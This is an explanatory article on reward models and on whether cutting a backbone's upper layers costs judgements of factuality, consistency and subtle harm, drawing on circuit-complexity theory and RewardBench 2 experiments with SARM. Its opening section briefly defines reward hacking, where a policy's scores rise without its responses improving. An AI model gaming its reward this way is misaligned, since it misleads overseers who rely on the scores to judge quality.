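# How reward model depth and backbone truncation affect what preferences a reward model can represent

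## What a reward model is and what it means to cut its backbone

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of text, usually an AI system's response to a prompt, a single number as a proxy for how much people would prefer it. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, draw N responses from it and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, the language model is called the policy. If the reward model can't distinguish a better response from a worse one, its scores don't push the policy toward the better one. The policy's scores may also rise without its responses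 improving, which is called reward hacking.

Most reward models are converted language models. The builder takes a pretrained network, called the backbone, and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small scoring head. The backbone is a stack of layers, often 32 in a model with eight billion parameters, and the builder can cut it by removing upper layers. What those layers do determines what the reward model loses without them, and whether it loses the ability to judge honesty, consistency and subtle harm before it loses easier judgements.

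### Layers, hidden states and the running sum

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in a typical eight-billion-parameter model) and passes these vectors up through the layers. The vector that a layer holds for one token is its hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer l as follows, with h_l for the hidden states on entry and Norm for a step that rescales each vector:

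a_l = SelfAttention(Norm(h_l))
ĥ_l = h_l + a_l
m_l = MLP(Norm(ĥ_l))
h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l

Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the hidden state at any layer is the token's original vector plus everything the layers below have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and points out that information stays in it unless a later layer deletes it. The vector also has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a scoring head that fits on layer 32 also fits on layer 16, which makes the backbone easy to cut.

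### From hidden state to score

The usual head is a single linear layer, r = w·h + b. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, h is normally the final hidden state of the last real token, often an end-of-text marker. These language models process text from left to right, so only the last position can hold information about the whole response.

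Since h is a sum, the score is a sum as well. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this to split a score exactly into one term per layer part, w·a_l and w·m_l, with the final Norm counted as part of the head. Striking out the upper layers' terms does not give the effect of cutting those layers. A layer's term measures what it added to h, but the effect of removing it also depends on how other layers respond to the change, and retraining alters all the terms.

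Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that response A beats response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Both depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither.

Suppose a user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. Response A correctly says that each side in a Test gets up to two innings, while response B, which is just as fluent, wrongly says that each side gets at least four. In this invented example, the hidden state has three entries, for tone, padding and factual accuracy, though real hidden states are seldom so easy to interpret. The head has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and bias b = 0.1.

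- Response A has h = (1.0, 0.4, 0.9), so r = 0.80 − 0.20 + 1.08 + 0.10 = 1.78.
- Response B has h = (1.1, 0.2, 0.1), so r = 0.88 − 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 1.00.

The difference is 0.78, so A has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss for the pair is 0.38. Training then changes w and the weights inside the layers to increase the difference.

Suppose that only the upper layers write the third entry, and we remove those layers. A's score falls to 0.70 and B's to 0.88. The model now scores the false answer slightly higher, and the loss rises to 0.79. Changing w can't recover the lost entry, because it is zero for both responses. The lower layers would have to learn to write it, and most of the dispute is about whether they can.

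Some reward models don't follow this pattern. Outcome reward models estimate at every token whether an answer will turn out correct, process reward models score each step of a solution, and generative reward models write a verdict as text.

### Five kinds of shallowness

Truncating and retraining is the procedure in the cricket example. The builder discards every layer above a chosen one, attaches a head there and trains the remaining model on preference pairs. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this to Llama 3 models, cutting them at the midpoint and adding a frozen component between the remaining layers and the head. This component re-expresses the hidden state as a large set of mostly inactive features. The lower layers stayed trainable, so they could in principle learn to do some of what the removed layers did.

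To probe a network, a researcher freezes it, collects hidden states from one layer and trains a small classifier on them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for whether its solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and got about 80 per cent accuracy at each. A reward model cut at one of those layers might do worse, because it learns from preferences rather than correctness labels, and because its head usually uses only the last token's hidden state, whereas the probe averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a solution. It might also do better, because retraining can adapt its layers.

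Early exit keeps the upper layers but computes the score from a lower layer, either for every input or only for inputs that look easy. If it reuses the head from the top of the network, a bad early score may mean only that this head does not suit the lower layer.

Removing a block of middle layers leaves the network with fewer steps of computation but keeps its trained final layers, which truncation removes.

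A smaller model has fewer layers, but it usually also differs in vector width and pretraining. A 16-layer model also isn't equivalent to the bottom half of a 32-layer one. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the shallow model went through the same sequence in coarser steps. Differences between a small and a large reward model are therefore weak evidence about what cutting the backbone would do.

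"Truncation" can also mean shortening the training text, which limits what the model receives but doesn't change its depth. For example, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, cut inputs to 512 tokens, removing text from the left to keep the response as complete as possible. Scoring a response partway through doesn't change the model's depth either. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) finds that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores at intermediate tokens and meaningful ones only near the end, but those tokens are positions in the text, not layers of the model.

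### Three senses of "can represent"

Someone who says that a shallow reward model cannot represent a preference may mean that the hidden state lacks the information, that a simple head cannot extract it, or that training does not find it.

The strongest claim against a truncated backbone, and the hardest to defend, is that it lacks the information a preference depends on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. By the same reasoning, the upper layers of a network cannot add information about the response, because they only process what the lower layers pass up. However, the head sees only a single token, and at a low layer attention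 may not yet have carried the relevant facts to that token.

Readability is where depth plausibly matters. Xu and colleagues define the usable information that X holds about Y, for a given family V of predictors, as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where each H_V is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach, first without X and then with it. Unlike Shannon's quantity, this one can grow through computation. Decrypting the message creates usable information for anyone who reads only plain text. For a reward model, V is roughly the set of linear heads and the log loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. A head with nothing to go on gives each response a probability of one half, at a loss of 0.693, and the usable information is the amount by which the best linear head gets below that on average. Upper layers may be worth having because they turn a tangled difference between two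 responses into one that a weighted sum can pick up.

A reward model won't use a difference it can read if training never puts weight on it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with different preference data. On their factuality test, the best model trained on one dataset scored 75.4 per cent and the best trained on another scored 62.5 per cent, though both had every layer. A truncated model that does badly on factuality may therefore have had the wrong data, so a fair test of depth has to hold the data fixed.

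Experiments differ in which of these senses they test. A probe tests readability for one kind of reader. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers often take a low probe score to mean that the information is absent, though on Xu and colleagues' account a stronger reader might still find it. A stronger probe can err in the opposite direction, because it may compute something the network never used. Truncating and retraining tests all three senses at once, so it is the most realistic experiment, but its failures are the hardest to diagnose.

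### Why anyone cuts, and what might be lost

The obvious reason to cut the backbone is to save computation and memory. Removing half the layers roughly halves the computation per score. The saving is smaller than it sounds in RLHF, because a reward model processes a finished response in one pass, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes is considerably less demanding than generating the response token by token. The saving matters more when a system has to rank many candidates quickly, but even then cutting layers isn't the only way to get it. Guo and colleagues built a linear reward function that reuses hidden states the policy has already computed, taken from all its layers. It has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have seven to thirteen billion.

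Another motive for cutting the backbone is interpretability. Zhang and colleagues wanted scores that a person could trace to recognisable features. They chose the midpoint partly because earlier research associated the late layers with predicting the next token, which a reward model does not do. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refined the current prediction and computed little that later tokens reused. But this evidence comes from language models predicting the next token, and preference training can repurpose the upper layers.

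The competing hypothesis, which is the one under test, is that shallow reward models first lose the judgements that need more steps of computation. A transformer has no loop across its layers, so depth limits how many steps can build on one another. Judging tone, length and formatting should need few steps, while checking a claim against stored knowledge, or one passage against another, should need more. To confirm the hypothesis, accuracy would have to fall sooner or further on the harder judgements than on the easy ones as layers are removed. A general decline in accuracy would not be enough.

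Honesty, strictly, is a relation between what a speaker says and what it believes, but a reward model receives only the text. Its score can instead track whether the claims are true, whether the stated confidence fits the evidence and whether the framing misleads. A response has long-range consistency when its later parts agree with its earlier parts and with the conditions set in the prompt. Subtle harm is harm that no single word reveals, such as a polite, well-organised answer that would help someone do something dangerous. To score that answer lower, a model has to connect the content with its likely use.

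### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, a benchmark from Malik and colleagues, covers some of this with 1,865 prompts in six categories. Researchers were still using it in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) included it among five tests.

| Category | Prompts | What sets a correct response apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No hallucinations or other factual errors |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
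| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | Any one of several equally valid answers |

Outside Ties, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if the correct one scores highest. Random scoring would succeed 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on a test with pairs, so results in the two formats are not directly comparable. A model that ordered each pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pick the correct response from four about 73 per cent of the time.

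The Ties category instead uses prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the right answers. If red scores 2.0, green 1.7 and the wrong answer 0.5, the margin is 1.2 and the spread is 0.3, so both conditions hold. Because Ties fits the four-response format poorly, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left it out and used the other 1,763 prompts.

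The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores. A 12-point fall in Factuality alone would lower it by only two points, so testing the hypothesis requires the category scores. Factuality is the category closest to honesty. It includes the cricket question, and one of the rejected answers has both teams playing "a minimum of four innings each". Malik and colleagues got some of the wrong answers by telling models to insert subtle errors, and found that reward models had more trouble with the errors that models made unprompted. Safety is the category closest to subtle harm, but several leading reward models scored above 95 per cent on it in 2025, so a truncated model could keep a high Safety score and still miss harder cases. No category tests long-range consistency.

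## What theory says a fixed number of layers can compute

Theory is most relevant to judgements of long-range consistency. To notice that the end of a response contradicts its beginning, a reward model may have to connect several statements, each of which depends on the one before. Theorists have worked out how many layers a transformer, the type of network behind almost all reward models, needs to follow chains like this. Their results favour deeper networks, but they don't show that removing half of a backbone's layers would make a reward model lose the ability to make any particular judgement.

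### Constant depth and the class TC0

The best-known limit comes from William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes only functions in the class TC0, provided that it stores each number in roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. TC0 contains the problems that circuits, which are networks of simple gates, can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in the input length, and the circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

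A transformer processes every token of a text at once, which makes it fast to train. Only its layers run one after another, so a fixed number of layers limits what it can compute.

TC0 includes substantial computations such as counting, sorting and multiplying long numbers. Theorists believe that it excludes state tracking, such as following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps. They believe the same of graph connectivity, the problem of determining whether any path leads from one point in a network to another. Connectivity is an abstract version of checking whether a conclusion follows from a chain of statements.

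*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can solve both problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input requires only a fixed number of extra layers. With depth fixed, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even logarithmic depth is probably not enough to decide whether a set of Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules, can all be true together. This is a consistency judgement, so there are probably some consistency judgements that no backbone of ordinary depth can make once the input is long enough.

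### Eight claims in three rounds

Suppose that a response about the history of a village makes these eight claims:

1. The mill opened in 1850.
2. The school opened 10 years after the mill.
3. The chapel opened 5 years after the school.
4. The station opened 10 years after the chapel.
5. The bank opened 5 years after the station.
6. The library opened 5 years after the bank.
7. The hospital opened 10 years after the library.
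8. The hospital opened in 1880.

No two of these claims conflict on their own. But if the mill opened in 1850, the hospital must have opened in 1895, so the last claim contradicts the first. Someone reading in order would need seven steps to find this out. A transformer can do it in three rounds because it processes all positions in parallel. In each round, a position attends to an earlier one and combines their information, so the number of claims it covers doubles from one to two, then four, then eight.

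| Round | At claim 2 | At claim 4 | At claim 6 | At claim 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School opened in 1860 | Station opened 15 years after school | Library opened 10 years after station | Library opened in 1870 |
| 2 | | Station opened in 1875 | | Station opened in 1860 |
| 3 | | | | 1875 conflicts with 1860 |

Each position attends only backwards, as a left-to-right model requires, and the conflict appears at the end of the text, where the scoring head takes its input.

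Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved a version of this for a task in which the model hops through a string of letters. In each hop, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop from the final a leads to b, and the second leads to c. They showed that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four layers are therefore enough for seven hops, the distance from claim 8 to claim 1, and 14 layers are enough for 8,191 hops.

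Transformers can learn this doubling method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on up to 16 hops in strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers could follow four hops, those with five could follow eight, and those with six could follow all 16. Their attention patterns matched the method's intermediate steps.

The village example takes more work than the letters example because a model also has to assemble tokens into claims, recognise that claims 7 and 8 concern the same hospital, and add and subtract years. If each round takes one layer, a 14-layer model has 11 layers left for this extra work. Theory therefore doesn't rule out a 14-layer model that catches the contradiction, but it doesn't show that preference training would produce one.

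*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) constructs a task on which doubling fails. The prompt contains a series of lookup tables, largest first, and the model must use them in reverse order. It picks each entry using the result of the previous lookup and numbers that come only at the end of the prompt. The positions holding an early table can't access those later numbers, and the later positions don't have room to copy the whole table. A small left-to-right model therefore needs roughly one layer per lookup. An encoder, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, needs only about log L layers for L lookups. The village claims avoid the problem because each is short enough to merge with its neighbour before the model processes the text that determines how it will be used.

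### Fourteen layers against twenty-eight

Most of these limits describe what happens when the input grows and the depth stays fixed. Depths of 14 and 28 layers are both fixed, so the TC0 result puts both models in the same class and can't distinguish them. Comparing them requires knowing the input length at which each model starts to fail.

Chen and colleagues show that an L-layer model can't do L lookups if H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. A typical eight-billion-parameter model has 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, so H·d·p is 65,536, or 2^16. With a single layer, the exponent on the right is 1/16, so the condition holds only for prompts of at least 2^256 tokens. With 14 layers, the exponent is 2^(−56), and the prompt would have to be even longer. The theorem shows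 that one extra layer can make a hard task easy, but it doesn't apply to a response of 500 words.

The log-depth results give more useful numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction tracks state over n symbols with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 28-layer model can therefore handle at least 32 symbols and a 14-layer model at least four, though a better construction might handle more.

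Their experiments suggest that trained models do handle more. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, much like the five cups, and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. The best model at each depth roughly fitted the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n the length reached. The line gives about 74 tokens at 14 layers and about 560 at 28, although 28 is beyond the depths they tested. When they instead widened a six-layer model, each doubling of its width added only about seven tokens.

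This result is the best theoretical reason to expect a halved backbone to lose some ability. If the line carried over to reward models, halving the depth would shorten the longest chain a model could follow by a factor of seven or eight. But in this task every token changes the state, and few responses contain 74 updates that each depend on the last. The networks also learned only this task, while a language model's lower layers have many other functions. So the result suggests a loss on chains of many dozens of steps, such as long calculations or program traces, more than on detecting a single contradiction in an essay.

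### Which conjectures the results need

Several of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, and one widely used conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was recently refuted. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. According to ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. The strong form of the hypothesis, SETH, is also false, because it implies ETH. Results that assumed either hypothesis have lost that support, but their conclusions may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

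None of the results about depth described above assumes ETH or SETH.

| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers compute only functions in TC0 | None |
| They can't track state over unlimited inputs | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| They can't decide connectivity in unlimited directed graphs | TC0 is smaller than NL |
| Logarithmic depth is enough for both problems | None |
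| About log k layers are enough for k hops | None |
| Small models need about log k layers for k hops | One cycle versus two cycles |
| Small L-layer decoders can't do L lookups | None |

NC1 is the class of problems that simple circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, and NL is a class defined by very limited memory. The cycle conjecture concerns many computers, each with a small memory, that exchange messages in rounds. It holds that the number of rounds they need to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points grows with log N. Sanford and colleagues could use it because a transformer layer behaves much like one round of messages. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model produced by 7 October, contains no title about this conjecture or about TC0 and NC1.

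The refutation of ETH also shows that a result about growing inputs can make no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Different hidden states, unreadable differences

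A shallow reward model should rarely fail because two different responses produce identical hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that language models are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that attention, normalisation and the linear maps in a transformer can each send different vectors to the same output, so the network isn't injective over all possible input vectors. It still treats language models as invertible on real inputs, which are strings of tokens.

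Finite precision limits how many strings a hidden state can distinguish. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds at most 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible strings than hidden states, although nearly all those strings are gibberish. Rounding is likely to matter more, because at a low layer, one changed date in a long response might shift the last token's hidden state too little to change its 16-bit values.

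Where a difference does survive, the important quantity is the usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, that the hidden state gives the scoring head. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this quantity may be small if the state encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

Consistency is a good example. Suppose a response gives the hospital's opening date twice, each time as 1880 or 1895. A low layer stores the two mentions as x₁ and x₂, with 0 for 1880 and 1 for 1895, so the response is consistent when x₁ = x₂. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear head on x₁ and x₂ can't separate consistent responses from inconsistent ones, because any choice of weights gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same average score as (0, 1) and (1, 0). The head does best by giving each response in a pair a probability of one half, so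 the usable information is zero, even though x₁ and x₂ fully determine whether a response is consistent. If one more layer computes |x₁ − x₂|, the head needs only a negative weight on that number, and the usable information rises towards its maximum of one bit per pair.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single examples, which can be negative when a model would do better to ignore its input. For a preference pair, the value is 1 + log₂ P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice. If we treat the head in the earlier cricket example as the best available, the full model gave the accurate response a probability of 0.69, for a value of 0.46 bits. After the cut, the probability fell below one half and the value was −0.14 bits. Averaging these values over each category of a benchmark would show whether truncation removes more usable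 information about factual accuracy than about tone. Raw accuracy is cruder because it counts narrow and easy wins equally.

### Judging, producing and reasoning in writing

A reward model doesn't have to produce the response it scores, and judging may take fewer steps. In 3-SAT, there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding values that satisfy every clause. But a network can check a proposed solution by examining the clauses in parallel and confirming that all of them hold, so the number of sequential steps needn't grow with the number of clauses. A response that shows its working can similarly reduce the steps a reward model needs. If the village response had written the year after every claim, one comparison would have been enough to find the contradiction, because claim 7 would have put the hospital in 1895, right before claim 8 put it in 1880.

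That advantage depends on what the response contains. A bare factual claim includes no working to check, so the reward model needs the relevant knowledge itself. A subtly harmful answer doesn't spell out its likely use. The policy also does far more sequential computation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the network. A 28-layer policy that writes 500 tokens runs up to 14,000 layers in sequence, while a standard reward model on the same backbone runs 28.

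A reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring gets serial steps in the same way. Chen and colleagues proved, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that these steps can make up for missing layers, since a small one-layer transformer can do L lookups if it writes L steps. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with enough written reasoning can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm.

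But the written reasoning has to be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if its number of reasoning steps is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. To follow k hops, Sanford and colleagues found that a one-layer model must write at least k tokens unless it is very wide, whereas a deeper model needs only about log k layers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that to compose functions repeatedly, a model must write reasoning whose length grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Each written token carries only about 17 bits of the top layer's result, while each layer passes a full vector for every token to the next layer.

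Written reasoning adds serial computation less efficiently than depth does, but a model can produce hundreds of tokens of it. A 14-layer reward model that reasons before scoring may follow longer chains of reasoning than a 28-layer one that returns a number immediately. A comparison of depths is therefore fair only if both models reason in writing or neither does.

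## Experiments that cut the backbone and train a reward model on what is left

Theory doesn't settle whether the lower layers of a real backbone can learn to do what the upper layers did. The most direct test is to cut one backbone at several depths, train a reward model on each piece and compare the scores in each category. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, while choosing a layer for their interpretable reward model, SARM. Their results partly support the hypothesis. With 10 layers left, the reward model kept nearly all of its ability in safety but lost much more in factual accuracy and mathematics. With 14 layers left, it lost very little in any category.

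### How SARM works

SARM stands for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. It has a frozen component that turns each hidden state into a set of features, most of them inactive. This component comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from those features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as instructions for committing a crime. The procedure has four steps.

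1. Run 50 million passages of web text through the backbone and collect the hidden states of one layer, by default the middle one. Zhang and colleagues take only the last token of each sentence, because the reward model will later read only the last token of a response.
2. Train the autoencoder on these hidden states. For a hidden state x, it computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b, where TopK sets all but the k largest features to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. In the 3B model, x has 3,072 entries, z has 49,152 and k is 144.
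3. Discard every layer above the chosen one. Attach the encoder (the part that computes z), freeze it, and put a linear head on the features, so that the score is r = Σ w_i z_i.
4. Train the remaining layers and the head for three epochs on the 80,000 preference pairs of the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The remaining layers reach the head only through a fixed encoder that passes on 144 features at a time.

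### Scores at five depths

Zhang and colleagues built a version at each of five depths and tested them all on RewardBench 2.

| Layers kept | Overall | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 38.8 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 49.2 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 38.7 |
| 14 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 35.6 | 60.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 56.0 |
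| 21 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 55.6 |
| 28 (all) | 62.9 | 57.7 | 36.3 | 61.2 | 85.5 | 80.8 | 56.2 |

The overall score levels off at the midpoint. The top 14 layers together add less than half a point, and the model with 21 layers outscores the full one.

Below the midpoint, the raw falls are a poor guide to which ability suffers most, because random guessing already scores 25 per cent and the full-depth scores vary widely. A fairer measure is how much of the full model's margin over guessing a cut model keeps:

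share kept = (score − 25) / (full-depth score − 25)

In Math, the 10-layer model keeps (49.2 − 25) / (61.2 − 25) = 24.2 / 36.2, or 67 per cent. The correction doesn't suit Ties, which has no 25 per cent guessing rate. For the other categories, the shares in per cent are:

| Category | 7 layers | 10 layers | 14 layers | 21 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 31 | 96 | 99 | 103 |
| Factuality | 38 | 76 | 94 | 103 |
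| Focus | 25 | 76 | 103 | 110 |
| Math | 60 | 67 | 98 | 105 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 56 | 61 | 94 | 83 |

The 10-layer column roughly matches the hypothesis. The model still detects when a response should refuse, but it loses a quarter of its margin over guessing in Factuality and a third in Math. Adding four layers recovers most of the loss. The Precise Instruction Following row is weak evidence, because the full model beats guessing by only 11 points there and a single prompt changes the share of that margin retained by more than five percentage points.

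Focus doesn't fit this pattern as well. At 10 layers it loses as much as Factuality, even though the full model gets 81 per cent of Focus prompts right and telling whether a response answers the question seems easy. This is possibly because the model has to relate the response to the prompt, whereas it can often recognise a refusal from the response's wording alone.

With only seven layers, the order reverses, and the model keeps 60 per cent of its margin in Math but only 31 per cent in Safety. Going from 7 to 10 layers adds 39 points to Safety and 2 to Math, while going from 10 to 14 adds 2 to Safety and 11 to Math. The two shallowest models may get their Math scores from surface cues, such as whether a solution looks complete, and checking the working may need a few more layers. This explanation is consistent with the hypothesis. Even so, cutting the backbone to seven layers would lose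 the easy judgements as well as the hard ones.

### How firm the 10-layer result is

Zhang and colleagues apparently trained one model per depth, so some of these differences could be chance. The 10-layer model got 22 fewer prompts right than the full model in Math, 37 fewer in Factuality and about 12 fewer in Safety. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points for the 12-point fall in Math and about 3 points for the 8-point fall in Factuality, so both falls are probably real. The evidence that Math fell further than Safety is weaker, because the difference between the two falls is 9.4 points with a standard error of nearly 6. These standard errors are probably too large because both models answered the same prompts, but they also leave out variation between training runs, which would increase them.

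In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained nine models that all kept 14 layers and differed only in the width or sparsity of the autoencoder, which gives some idea of that variation. These models scored from 57.7 to 63.4 in Math, from 54.7 to 60.3 in Factuality and from 84.2 to 88.8 in Safety. The 10-layer model scored far below this range in Math, clearly below it in Factuality and just below it in Safety. Every category score of the 21-layer and 28-layer models lies within the 14-layer range, so these results provide no evidence that the top half of the backbone helped.

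A possible copying error complicates the comparison with full depth. The published scores for the 28-layer model match those for a 14-layer model with a double-width autoencoder in every column except Safety, where they differ by 0.05. If the 28-layer scores are the ones copied by mistake, the best remaining baseline is the 21-layer model. Compared with that model, the 10-layer model keeps 93 per cent of the margin in Safety, 74 per cent in Factuality and 64 per cent in Math, so the pattern still holds.

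The autoencoder may also exaggerate the damage from cutting the backbone at low layers. Every version has one, and at a low layer it may discard information that an ordinary linear head could have used. We can't tell from these results how much of the damage comes from the missing layers and how much from the encoder. The results also come from a single, fairly small backbone.

Another limit is that no category tests honesty or subtle harm. Zhang and colleagues looked at what activates the features in a larger version of SARM. The features that lower the score most tend to concern overt wrongdoing, such as hacking, stealing credit card details and destroying evidence. A polite answer that would help someone do harm without mentioning any of this might activate none of them. One feature that raises the score activates on numerical calculations. Two of the passages that activate it seem to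 answer the same heating problem, but one gives 2,496 joules and the other 2,508. They can't both be right, so this feature seems to reflect the presence of a calculation more than its correctness, though other features may track correctness better.

### Half of an 8B model against a whole one

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to the lower 16 layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The truncated model scored 73.6 overall, higher than any published result they compared it with. The most relevant comparison is Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, which keeps all 32 layers and comes from the team that released the 80,000 preference pairs.

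| Model | Layers | Overall | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 16 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| SARM with a random encoder | 16 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 32 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |

Nearly three-quarters of SARM's 1.8-point lead over the Skywork model comes from the Ties category, and the Skywork model scores higher in Factuality and Safety, the two categories closest to honesty and subtle harm. The lead therefore doesn't establish that half a backbone is better than a whole one.

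The models differ in more than depth. SARM has an encoder with about 300 million parameters, which learned its features from a billion tokens of extra text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the overall score dropped to 68.4, well below Skywork's. When they trained the autoencoder on every token instead of only the ends of sentences, the score was 71.5. So at a constant depth of 16 layers, the choice of encoder alone changes the overall score by five points, enough to put SARM above or below the full-depth model. Skywork's score comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and its training settings may also have differed. A clean test would train 16-layer and 32-layer versions of one backbone in the same way, each with an ordinary linear head.

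SARM includes one better-matched comparison, between 16 layers of the 8B model and all 28 layers of the 3B model. Both went through the same procedure with the same preference data, and they have roughly similar parameter counts (4.3 and 3.4 billion, including the encoders). The 16-layer model scored 73.6 overall and 68.5 in Factuality, while the 28-layer model scored 62.9 and 57.7. Width and pretraining evidently matter a great deal, and the number of layers alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model judges facts.

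### A small head on a frozen middle layer

SARM's remaining layers could adapt during training, but *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backbone frozen, which makes its reward model closer to a probe. The method runs preferred and rejected responses through the network up to a chosen layer, then uses a published sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that are more common in preferred responses and 128 more common in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in hidden-state space. The reward model measures how far the last token's hidden state extends along each of the 256 directions, and a small network turns these measurements into a score. Only this network, with 0.13 million parameters, needs training, and about 1,000 preference pairs are enough.

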